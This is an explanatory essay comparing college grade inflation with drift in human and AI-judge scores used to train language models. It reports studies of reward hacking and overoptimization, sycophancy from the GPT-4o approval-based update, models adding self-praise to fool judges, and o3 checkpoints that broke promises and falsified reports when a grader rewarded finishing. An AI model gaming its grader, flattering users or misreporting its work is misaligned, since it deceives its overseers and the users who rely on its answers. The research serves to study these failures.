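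Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied the many-facet Rasch model to human labels for AI. The model suits raters who share the same criteria but differ in how strictly they apply them. Annotators may not share the same criteria, however. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. A single number for severity can't correct for that difference. Asking the same annotators to repeat their ratings wouldn't reveal it either, because each can apply their own meaning consistently for years.

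### What pairwise comparison cancels

Developers often avoid the problem of severity by asking annotators which of two answers is better. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of the two answers, $r_A$ and $r_B$, so the rater's severity α cancels:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\big((r_A-\alpha)-(r_B-\alpha)\big)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The severity would also cancel if the rater became more lenient every month, as long as the leniency applied equally to both answers in a pair. This is a real advantage over star ratings, and it means that the simplest kind of grade inflation can't enter comparison data.

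A change in what the rater likes doesn't cancel. Suppose raters also respond to warmth. Let w be the warmth of an answer and β the weight that the rater gives it:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\big(r_A-r_B+\beta(w_A-w_B)\big)$$

Suppose answer A is one point better than answer B, but B is two points warmer. A rater who gives warmth no weight (β = 0) chooses A 73% of the time. At β = 0.5 the rater chooses each answer half the time, and at β = 1 the rater chooses A only 27% of the time, though the answers haven't changed. A reward model trained on the choices made at β = 1 would learn to score B higher, and a language model trained with that reward model would learn to write more answers like B.

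Careless ratings don't average out either. If a tired rater picks at random between two answers in 40% of cases and otherwise chooses the better one, A, 73% of the time, A's overall share falls to about 64%. A reward model fitted to those choices would still score A higher, but by about 0.57 points instead of 1.

Comparing two answers can also produce a different result from rating each one. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments from 1971 in which people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option the higher number. Developers who switch from ratings to comparisons may therefore change what they measure, as well as remove the effect of how harshly each rater scores.

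### Inconsistent preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether annotators' preferences are stable before deciding how to combine them. They looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets with scores from 0 to 100. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, and found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

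Some PRISM annotators rated the same exchange more than once and gave it different scores. One scored a model's offer to help, in reply to a user's "Hello", 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. The researchers sorted 44 such inconsistencies by likely cause, based on their own reading of the content. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 cases, including the greeting, and seemed to have formed one on the spot in 14. Most of the remaining five showed signs of misreading. Because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, these proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

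In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, small changes in wording had large effects. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Across prompts the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, so their errors would not average out the way random errors largely do. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The scale itself may explain part of the link between consistency and harm ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators in this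 way would produce a better reward model.

An annotator can waver for years around the same average, so inconsistency alone isn't drift. But the average rating could drift if the mix of annotators changed. If the less consistent kind grew from half of the workforce to three quarters and the 13.2-point gap stayed the same, the average harm rating would fall by 3.3 points with no change in the prompts. Screening for such people when hiring would be hard, since demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency.

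### Changes in the rater's state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that long periods of stressful work may alter which answers annotators prefer, and that many annotators' preferences could change together as a result. Annotators may move between comparing chatbot answers and labeling violent or abusive material for the same company, and strain from one task could affect their choices in the other. If s is the annotator's state, the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula becomes r(A | s), and the reward model learns from the average over all the states in the data.

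Suppose annotators in their usual state prefer A to B 73% of the time, and annotators under strain only 27% of the time. If strained annotators supply 30% of the labels, A's overall share is about 59%. Collecting a million more labels under the same conditions would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 73%.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and report no measured effect on preference labels. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, with less from preference comparison. Testing the hypothesis would require records that outsiders rarely have. Preference datasets often include the time of each choice, but they don't reliably identify the rater and usually leave out workload, breaks and what the rater saw earlier.

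Direct evidence of long-run inflation in annotation data is hard to obtain for a similar reason. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used preference datasets rarely contain two ratings of the same output by the same person. The long-term studies described above cover freelancers, wine, university courses and dancing. They make upward drift in annotators' scores plausible, especially for absolute ratings, but they don't establish that it has happened or how large it would be.

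### User approval and the GPT-4o update

The evidence is clearer that user approval can distort training. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

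OpenAI published its explanation that May in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked helpful on their own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

For example, suppose a frank answer scores 3 on the main reward and 0 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 2 and 1. If the developer gives approval a weight of 0.5, the frank answer wins by 3 to 2.5. If the weight is 1.5, the flattering answer wins by 3.5 to 3. The developer has changed the weight, but the users' standards are the same. Correcting for generous users wouldn't help, because subtracting a constant from all of a user's ratings leaves the preference for flattery in place.

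OpenAI's usual checks before release didn't stop the update. Offline tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The trial shared a weakness with student ratings of instructors, since users who enjoy flattery tend to rate a flattering model highly.

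Paid annotators judge answers to someone else's question, so flattery may tempt them less, but they aren't immune to it. Sharma and colleagues analyzed existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views (cited in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk).

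## How AI judges' scores drift

An AI judge's scores can drift when a developer replaces the judge, rewrites its instructions, or trains it further. Scores can also rise faster than quality while the judge stays the same, because the model that writes the answers learns what earns a high score.

### Replacing the judge

New language models come out every few months, so developers who use one as a judge often have to decide whether to switch. Zhang and Yang tested the effect of switching alone. They used 348 research proposals based on machine learning conference submissions, whose soundness and faults human reviewers had already assessed. An older and a newer version of each of three models, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral Small, scored the same proposals under the same instructions. The researchers used a fixed copy of each version so that it couldn't change during the study.

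They write a judge's score for a proposal x as

$$s(x)=g\big(w\cdot z(x)+b\big)$$

Here z(x) stands for the judge's assessments of the proposal on criteria such as soundness and novelty, and w for the weight of each criterion. The constant b shifts every total by the same amount, and g converts the total into a mark on the scale.

Suppose proposal A gets 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, while B gets 5 and 8. With weights of 0.7 for soundness and 0.3 for novelty, A's total is 6.8 and B's is 5.9. A new version of the judge can differ in three ways:

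- The level shifts. If b goes up by 0.5, the totals become 7.3 and 6.4, and A is still ahead.
- The order changes. If the weights become 0.4 and 0.6, the totals become 5.6 and 6.8, and B overtakes A.
- The scores lose resolution. If g turns every total between 5 and 8 into a 7, both proposals get a 7. This is an extreme form of compression.

When a new judge's scores are generally higher or lower than the old judge's, a developer can often correct the difference with a simple conversion. If the new judge also ranks proposals differently, no conversion of the old scores can predict the new ranking, because two proposals with the same old score may now get different scores. And if the new judge gives every proposal a 7, no conversion can recover the differences between them from the new scores.

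The switch from Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.6 mostly raised scores across the board. On a pool of 220 proposals, the new version's average was 0.33 standard deviations higher, with higher scores for weak, middling and strong proposals alike. On the same pool, Gemma 4 scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did and strong ones 0.43 higher. These changes largely cancelled out, so Gemma 4's average was only slightly lower, and comparing averages alone would miss them.

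Mistral Small 3.2 gave nearly every proposal the same score, so its scores no longer separated good proposals from bad ones. The model could still detect the difference. When the researchers asked it only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in clean ones, which the older version had failed to do. Rewording the instructions restored part of the spread in scores. On a set of code reviews, the new version distinguished good from bad normally, so a developer who had tested it only on code would have missed the problem.

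A change in scores can also be an improvement. The study's test items included 12 clean proposals and 12 flawed ones. The gap between the two groups' average scores grew from 1.88 to 3.17 standard deviations with the new Qwen and from 1.00 to 3.92 with the new Gemma. Qwen 3.5 had marked clean proposals too low, and Gemma 3 had marked flawed ones too high. A developer who forced the new scores to match the old ones would bring back those errors.

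Some of the turnover in the top 30% of proposals is due to chance, because rescoring the proposals with the same version also changes the set somewhat. Switching versions added another 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

Zhang and Yang tested whether newer versions score differently because they know more about the research. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same short list of facts about each proposal. The gap between versions shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero, and it shrank more when the lists contained irrelevant facts. They conclude that the versions respond differently to the same information.

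### Newer judges are not consistently harsher

Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They later added two pairs of models that companies host on their own servers. Sunkavalli made five more comparisons with the Brazilian essays, which came from a set of 2,377.

The table shows how the average score changed in each case. The first five rows come from Zhang and Yang and are in standard deviations. The others come from Sunkavalli and are in points on the 1,000-point scale. A plus sign means the replacement was more lenient.

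| Old judge | Replacement | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | Qwen 3.6 | +0.33 |
| Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 | −0.11 (could be chance) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Mistral Small 3.2 | +0.45 (most scores identical) |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | −0.73 |
| DeepSeek flash | DeepSeek pro | +0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 points |
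| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 points |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 points |

Five replacements were more lenient and five were stricter, so newer models are not always stricter judges. The direction can also reverse within one family. Sonnet 4.5 was more lenient than its predecessor, and Sonnet 4.6 was then much stricter. Ten cases are too few to show how often each kind of change happens, and the DeepSeek row compares two tiers of model, not an older and a newer version.

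Severity matters most where a score decides whether something passes. Nova Lite scored the Brazilian essays an average of 148 points below the human reference. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays would have passed on the human scores but failed on Nova Lite's.

Some of the predictions Sunkavalli wrote down before collecting the data were wrong. One was that new versions would change in severity while a standard measure of their agreement with human scores stayed the same. Agreement clearly changed in four of the five comparisons. The measure, quadratic weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and it penalizes large gaps more than small ones. It fell from 0.36 to 0.25 when Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5 and its scores were further from the human average, though the correlation with human scores barely changed (0.51 and 0.53). Kappa rose from 0.18 to 0.33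 with Nova 2 Lite, whose scores were closer to the human average than its predecessor's.

Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity would change which judges agree best with humans. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but chance could explain each swap. The test could have missed small effects. A third prediction was that the judges would be as accurate as a second trained human rater, but even the best judge matched that accuracy on only one of four English essay sets. Averaging several scores from the same judge made the result more stable but no more accurate, because averaging doesn't correct a judge that is, say, 100 points too strict.

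Changing a judge's instructions can affect scores as much as changing the model. When Sunkavalli reworded the scoring guide, the judges' order from most lenient to most severe barely changed in Portuguese but changed considerably in English. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones raised some judges' averages and lowered others', by up to 0.79 standard deviations. In contrast, changing the randomness of the judges' output moved their averages by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

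The nearest equivalent in a college is a new instructor taking over a course. Instructors also differ in severity, but a college has many of them and they leave at different times, so replacing one hardly affects the overall average. When a developer uses a single judge for everything, replacing that judge changes every score at once.

Grade inflation also moves marks in one direction, because student ratings, enrolment and complaints all push them upward. No similar pressure acts on scores from successive versions of an AI judge, so replacing the judge is likely to make scores jump both up and down rather than rise over a long period. That could change if a developer chose judges by how well its own model scored, much as students choose lenient courses.

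### Training the judge

Training can make a judge more lenient without anyone intending it. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) provides a clear example. Researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University wanted to improve a model with almost no new human data. They built on an earlier method called Self-Rewarding, in which a model writes answers, scores them itself and trains on the results. That method made the model better at answering but not at judging, so the researchers also had the same model judge its own judgements.

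They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model by current standards, and first trained it briefly on answers that people had ranked. Each round of the main method then worked as follows:

1. The model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts.
2. Acting as a judge, it scored every answer 11 times on a five-point scale, with written reasoning. The average became the answer's score.
3. For each prompt, a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer formed a training pair.
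4. The model then took the answer whose 11 scores varied most and compared the judgements of it two at a time, choosing the more accurate one. This is the "meta-judge" step. The best and worst judgements formed a second kind of training pair.
5. Training on both kinds of pairs made the preferred answers and judgements more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The resulting model began the next round.

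The researchers ran four rounds but trained the judge only in the first two. The answers' win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2, an outside test in which a GPT-4 model compares answers.

The judge also began to give higher scores. When two judgements of the same answer gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first, and 98% of the time after one round of training. To measure the effect on scores, the researchers had each version of the judge score answers from the original Llama model. The average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. Since the original model wrote the answers every time, the rise reflects score drift, not better answers.

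The loop explains how a mild preference for higher scores could grow so quickly. Suppose the judge gives an answer a 4 half the time and a 5 half the time. If the meta-judge prefers the 5 in 63% of comparisons between the two, most of the training pairs favor the higher score, and the judge learns to give more 5s. Because the judge and the meta-judge are the same model, the training can also strengthen the meta-judge's preference for higher scores, and no one outside the loop checks whether the answer deserved a 4.

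The judge's rankings did not get worse as it became more lenient. On pairs of answers from the original model, its agreement with a GPT-4 judge rose from 51% before the first round to 57% after the fourth. But its agreement with human rankings improved only at first. The researchers also report that scores approached the maximum, which made further improvement hard to detect and left the judge less able to tell answers apart.

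Inflated scores do harm when they crowd together at the top of the scale, as inflated grades do, because a good answer and a better one can then get the same score. A higher average would do no harm by itself, since training only requires knowing which answer is better.

The meta-judge's role is much like that of students who rate their instructors, since its approval determines how the judge marks in future. Unlike students, though, the meta-judge did not benefit from high scores, and its preference changed along with the judge's. That may be why two rounds of training produced a rise that took colleges decades.

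### How later methods keep self-judging in check

Later methods often tie the judge to an outside reference. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), a model writes a list of criteria before it answers a question. If the reward depended only on meeting those criteria, the model could write trivial ones, so the method also rewards answers for meeting a separate, trusted list.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) deals with the opposite error, a judge that finds too many faults. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to check mathematical proofs and used a second check to catch reported faults that didn't exist. Meta-Rewarding also evaluates judgements, but it determines which of two seems better, while DeepSeek's second check has the narrower task of determining whether a specific fault exists.

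Another approach is to replace scores with comparisons, which the Meta-Rewarding researchers had suggested as a remedy. *AudioRSI* (2026) does this for a model that answers questions about sound recordings. The model compares four of its own lines of reasoning in pairs, and each gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over its three comparisons. Because every comparison awards one point in total, the mean of the four averages is always 0.5, provided that the order within a pair makes no difference. As with human comparisons, this removes leniency but not a preference for wrong answers, so the method adds a separate reward for getting the final answer right.

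### Pleasing a judge that stays the same

A judge's scores can stop matching human scores even if the judge never changes. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this loss of agreement "judge drift" and notes that new kinds of users or questions can cause it. Training a model on the judge's scores is a particularly strong cause, because it shifts the model's answers toward whatever the judge rewards.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines reward overoptimization as training a model too hard against an imperfect reward, so that the reward keeps rising while real quality levels off and then falls. According to the survey, Gao and colleagues showed that the gap between reward and quality grows predictably as training continues. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the process, but each round helps less.

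*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses a judge's score for an answer y as a sum:

$$\text{score}(y)=\text{quality}(y)+\text{bias}(y)+\text{noise}$$

Bias here means anything that raises the score without making the answer better, such as extra length or flattery. Early in training, a model may have many ways to increase both quality and bias. Later, raising bias may be the easiest way to increase the score. If a change adds two points of bias and removes one point of quality, the score still rises by one. Training then encourages the change, so quality can fall while the score keeps rising.

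*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this drift in models that answer medical and scientific questions. During training, GPT-4o mini checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the share it marked as met became the reward. Every 20 steps, the researchers tested the model on separate questions. Both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored these answers, but training never used Sonnet's scores.

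On the medical test, both judges' scores rose at first. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On the science test, Sonnet's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe of Sunkavalli's twelve essay judges, so the gap at any one moment may only reflect its strictness. But a constant difference in severity would keep the two curves the same distance apart and couldn't make one fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Sonnet's own errors might have changed as the answers changed. They looked for other evidence and found that the answers had become less varied and more like templates.

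The researchers suggest that fixed criteria are easy to exploit. For example, an opening summary in bullet points might satisfy "well-organized" on every question, whatever the rest of the answer contains. They left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step so that no single trick would always work. On the science test, leaving out half the criteria raised Sonnet's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, but scores still fell 16.4 points from their peak.

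### Wrong answers that look right

Mathematics makes overoptimization easier to measure, because an answer key can replace the stronger judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the key. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou also limited its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers to study.

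Training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, but the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. Since the model was its own judge, it might have become more lenient, as in Meta-Rewarding. To check, Zhou had the judge from before training score a sample of wrong answers from both models. It accepted 65% of the original model's wrong answers and 89% of the trained model's, so the wrong answers had become more convincing.

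The wrong answers also convinced other judges. A Llama model's acceptance rate for them rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma model's from 76% to 92%. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma all had to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong answers passed. Using several judges therefore helps less than it might seem, because they can make the same mistakes. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded the model for matching the answer key instead, and the inflation disappeared.

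The more often a model is wrong, the more a judge can overstate its accuracy. If 20% of answers are correct, the judge can overstate accuracy by at most 80 percentage points, and in the main experiment it did so by about 74. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, the model's accuracy was already 84% before training, and the judge overstated it by about 9 points after training.

The judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own solution before assessing the model's, compared with 71.9% when Zhou merely told it to recompute the solution. This method works because the judge can check whether the two final answers match. It would be much harder to apply to essays or advice, where good answers can be quite different from each other.

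Developers encounter similar problems in practice. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how a computer system would respond to an action. The model learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its predictions, which raised the judge's score without making the predictions more accurate. The developers then gave no credit for self-praise in the parts of a response that should be fully predictable.

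A judge's score can also stay high while the answers get much worse. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) repeated an earlier test of models that write Python programs. For one trained model, the share of answers that weren't valid Python jumped from 0.4% to 67%, but the judge's score fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%. The score fell so little partly because it counted a problem as solved if the judge approved any of 32 attempts, and partly because the judge approved 61% of the invalid programs. Fetanat doesn't attribute the damage to training against a judge, because the cause is unknown and could be a fault in loading the model. Whatever the cause, a simple syntax check would have revealed the damage.

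### Models that follow the grader

A model can get high scores from a judge out of habit, without representing the judge. For example, it may have learned that summaries score well. More worryingly, it may work out what its grader rewards and act on that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this behavior in copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at four points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

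A model that follows its developer behaves the same as one that follows its grader as long as the developer and grader favor the same behavior, so the researchers made the two disagree. They trained one version of each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which implied that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They trained another version on documents with the two preferences reversed. If a model follows the grader, the two versions should behave differently.

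In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. An early copy of the model broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if they implied that it rewarded honesty. For a copy from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

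Højmark and colleagues tested whether the late copy was simply better at absorbing documents. They used harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. They also set those three against one another. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader. Their preferences changed much less when the grader wasn't involved, so a general tendency to follow documents can't explain the whole effect.

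The results apply to models without safety training and mostly to coding tasks, and the trend was weaker on two of the four main coding tests. The documents may also have drawn attention to honesty in general, since the early copy broke its promise less often after reading either set than before. Even so, the results cast doubt on what a good score means, since a model that keeps its promises because it expects a grader to reward honesty can get the same score as one that would keep them anyway. If such a model learned that its developer had replaced the judge, its behavior could change along with the scoring.

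Students also write for the person who marks their work, but they write only a few essays for one teacher before moving on to another. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the same judge scored its answers over hundreds of training steps. A teacher who saw the same opening paragraph in every essay would soon become suspicious, but an AI judge that scores each answer separately can't notice the repetition.

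A professor who gives a B to avoid an argument usually knows that the work deserved a C, and could return to the old standard. An AI judge that accepts a convincing wrong answer, however, has made a mistake, and starting out strict doesn't reliably prevent it. Zhou tested three sizes of Qwen judge. The one that initially accepted the fewest wrong answers (44%) accepted the most (93%) after the model had trained against it. A Llama judge that initially accepted only 13% held up better.

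## What caps and forced curves did to grades

Several American colleges have tried to control grades with rules that restrict different things. Suppose an instructor wants to give 100 students 60 A's, 30 B's and 10 C's, for an average of 3.5.

| Rule | What the instructor must do | A result that complies |
|---|---|---|
| Capped average of 3.33 | Bring the average down by any route | 43 A's, 47 B's, 10 C's |
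| Capped share of A's at 35% | Give no more than 35 A's | 35 A's, 55 B's, 10 C's |
| Full forced curve of 20% A, 50% B, 30% C | Give exactly these shares | 20 A's, 50 B's, 30 C's |
| Published median | Nothing | 60 A's, 30 B's, 10 C's, with a note that the median grade was an A |

The instructor could also meet the capped average by keeping all 60 A's and turning 17 of the B's into C's. Under a capped average, instructors can therefore protect the best students' grades by lowering those of weaker students.

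### Wellesley's B+ cap

Wellesley College, a selective women's college near Boston, capped average grades in fall 2004. The average in introductory and intermediate courses with at least 10 students was not supposed to exceed 3.33, a B+. A professor with an unusually strong class could write to the administration to justify a higher average.

Economics and most of the sciences already graded below the cap, so only the humanities and the other social sciences had to change. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, used the departments that didn't have to change as a comparison group. If Wellesley's students had become weaker or stronger overall, grades should have moved in both groups, so the difference between the two groups' grade changes estimates the cap's effect. The data covered 104,454 grades from fall 1998 to spring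 2008. The researchers left out the year before the cap, when the faculty was debating it and grades had already started to fall.

Average grades fell by about 0.22 points in the affected departments and 0.05 in the others, so the estimated effect of the cap was a drop of about 0.17 points, or a sixth of a letter grade. The estimate barely changed when the researchers compared the same students' grades across departments. They also found no sign that students with weaker entrance scores had moved into the affected departments. The cap therefore seems to have caused an intentional downward drift in grades.

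Instructors complied mainly by giving B's where they had given A's. Before the cap, about 29% of grades in the affected departments were straight A's, and that share fell by 14 percentage points. A's and A-minuses together fell by 18 points, while B's of all kinds rose by 17. The share of grades at C-minus or below hardly changed, so instructors did not preserve A's by giving their weakest students much lower grades. The share of students graduating magna cum laude, the middle of three levels of honours, fell from 20% to 16% in these departments.

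The cap lowered some groups' grades more than others. Grades in the affected departments fell by 0.36 points for Black students, about 0.3 for students with the lowest verbal or quantitative test scores, and only 0.08 for Latina students. Butcher and colleagues point out that grade compression may have hidden existing differences. If nearly everyone gets at least an A-minus, the student with the weakest A-minus has the furthest to fall when the marks spread out. In that case, the college can use the wider gaps to direct academic support to the students who need it. But the researchers also raise the possibility that more pressure over grades made some of these students perform worse.

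Students also responded by taking other courses. Compared with the unaffected departments, enrolment in the capped courses fell by about 18.6%, and the number of majors fell by about 30%. Advanced courses, which had no cap, showed no such change, so a general loss of interest in these subjects probably doesn't explain the drop. These figures overstate how many students left, though, because the comparison counts some moves twice. A student who switches from sociology to economics lowers enrolment in one group and raises it in the other. Economics gained the most majors, the other social sciences lost majors, and the humanities' share stayed flat.

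After the cap lowered grades, students' ratings of professors in the affected departments fell by 0.11 on a four-point scale. The share of students who strongly recommended their professor fell 5 points from 61%, and the share who did not recommend the professor rose from about 5% to just over 7%. This is better evidence than a simple correlation that strict grading lowers instructors' ratings, because the cap lowered grades for reasons unrelated to how well anyone taught.

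By spring 2006, average grades in the affected departments at Wellesley had risen slightly above the cap. Students and alumnae worried about competing with graduates of colleges that graded more generously, and some pointed to job application websites that rejected anyone with an average below 3.5. The faculty rescinded the policy after a review in 2018–19, according to Harvard College's report on grading (2023). Departments must now discuss their grading and report on it every year.

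### Princeton's targets

Princeton adopted a limit on the share of top grades in April 2004. The policy recommended that each department, over time, give A-range grades for no more than 35% of course work and 55% of juniors' and seniors' independent work (Eisgruber, 2013, *Charge to the Ad Hoc Committee to Review Policies Regarding Assessment and Grading*). The targets applied to departments, so a single class could go over 35%.

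Princeton's departments never quite met the target for courses. A's made up 41.8% of undergraduate course grades in 2010–13, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Fresh Look at Grading*. A faculty committee that reviewed the policy found that departments had become more consistent and that the policy seemed to have restrained inflation. The committee found no measurable harm to students' chances of getting jobs, fellowships or places in graduate school.

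The committee nevertheless recommended dropping the numerical targets. It concluded that people too often mistook them for quotas and that students felt they were competing for a limited supply of A's (Princeton University, *Princeton faculty approves changes to grading policy*, 2014). One student told the committee that friends wouldn't explain material to each other because they feared the person they helped would get a higher grade. The faculty removed the targets in October 2014 and asked each department to set its own standards.

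Princeton's grades began to fall a year before the policy took effect, which the committee attributed to greater awareness among the faculty. Grades also fell early at Wellesley. *A's Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight* (Cipriano, 2026) reports that the share of straight A's at Harvard dropped from 60% to 53% in fall 2025, after administrators urged instructors to be stricter but before the faculty had voted on any cap. Drawing attention to grades seems to be enough to lower them, at least for a while, so some of the effect people credit to a cap may come from the debate about it.

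That effect probably fades. Two-thirds of Princeton's course grades are now in the A range. Clarence Rowley, the engineering professor who chaired the 2014 committee, told Cipriano that it may have been "overly optimistic" to leave the matter to departments. Other professors there deny that standards have slipped. One economist says that students have far more resources for producing excellent work than they had ten years ago.

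Repealing the targets doesn't seem to have relieved the stress either. Students and faculty described stress as higher than ever, and one biologist suggested that a B feels more insulting when most grades are A's. Some instructors have begun giving the A+ to a fixed top share of their class, according to a recent Princeton University grading report.

### Cornell's published medians

Cornell tried to make grades more informative without limiting them. In April 1996 its Faculty Senate voted to publish the median grade of every course online and print it on transcripts. An A would look more impressive in a course with a median of B than in one where most students got an A. The Senate did not list lowering grades among its aims.

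Cornell carried out the plan in two steps, putting median grades online in 1998 and on transcripts only in 2008, according to Masci in *Students Question Median Grades*. For a decade, students could look up which courses were lenient, but employers saw no median beside the grade on a transcript. That helps explain the shift to lenient courses that Morrill describes. In *Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades*, Bar and Zussman (2005) studied the policy as a natural experiment while it was still fairly new. In later research with Vrinda Kadiyali, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, they found that the most able students were less drawn to lenient courses than others were.

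A shift like this can raise the average grade even if no instructor changes their standards. Suppose two courses have 100 students each and average grades of 3.0 and 3.6, for an overall average of 3.3. If 20 students move from the strict course to the lenient one and both course averages stay the same, the overall average rises to 3.36.

Cornell took the medians off its website in 2011 but kept them on transcripts until the Faculty Senate ended the practice in December 2023. The Cornell Daily Sun (2024) reports that the resolution cited research linking access to medians with grade inflation, along with students' complaints that the practice was demoralizing.

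### Harvard's 20 percent plus four

In 2023 Harvard College reviewed these cases and advised against a cap, because such policies tended to have bad side effects. It preferred regular discussions within departments. But a faculty committee recommended a cap in Harvard College's *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026), arguing that merely urging instructors to be strict wouldn't overcome the collective action problem for long.

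Harvard's faculty approved the cap in May 2026 by 458 votes to 201. From fall 2027, the number of straight A's in a course may not exceed 20% of the undergraduates enrolled, plus four. A class of 10 can have 6 A's, and a class of 100 can have 24. The cap doesn't apply to A-minuses or lower grades. An instructor who objects can ask to grade the course as satisfactory or unsatisfactory instead, but the course then doesn't count towards honours. The faculty rejected a "satisfactory-plus" grade for such courses by 364 to 292, as Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* reports.

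The committee tried to avoid the problems at other colleges. Its cap applies to each course rather than to a department's average over several years, and it doesn't limit A-minuses, so students' averages should fall only moderately. In a survey by the undergraduate association, 85% of respondents opposed the cap, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*. The committee expects about a third of grades to be A's, but the policy's effects are not yet known. The motion in Harvard College's *Revisions to Proposal for Updating Grading Policies* (2026) requires a review at the end of the third year.

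The committee bases its case for limiting only the A on Harvard's definitions of the grades. The handbook says that both the A and the A-minus show "full mastery of the subject", but that an A also shows "extraordinary distinction". In the committee's words, "Mastery is an absolute measure whereas distinction is a relative measure." Every student in a calculus class might master calculus, so limiting the grades for mastery would be unfair, but they can't all stand out from one another. The committee argues that the standard for an A should rise if students improve.

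This argument doesn't depend on why grades went up. The 2023 report warned that the crowding at the top might reflect better teaching, and the newer committee says it does not reflect better work. If an A is relative, it should be scarce in either case. But once every course reaches the limit, the number of A's can't show whether students are improving. The lower grades could still show it, since they remain absolute, but they aren't protected from inflation. Instructors are allowed to give an A-minus to everyone who doesn't get an A, which would move the crowding to A-minus.

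### Percentile ranks for honours

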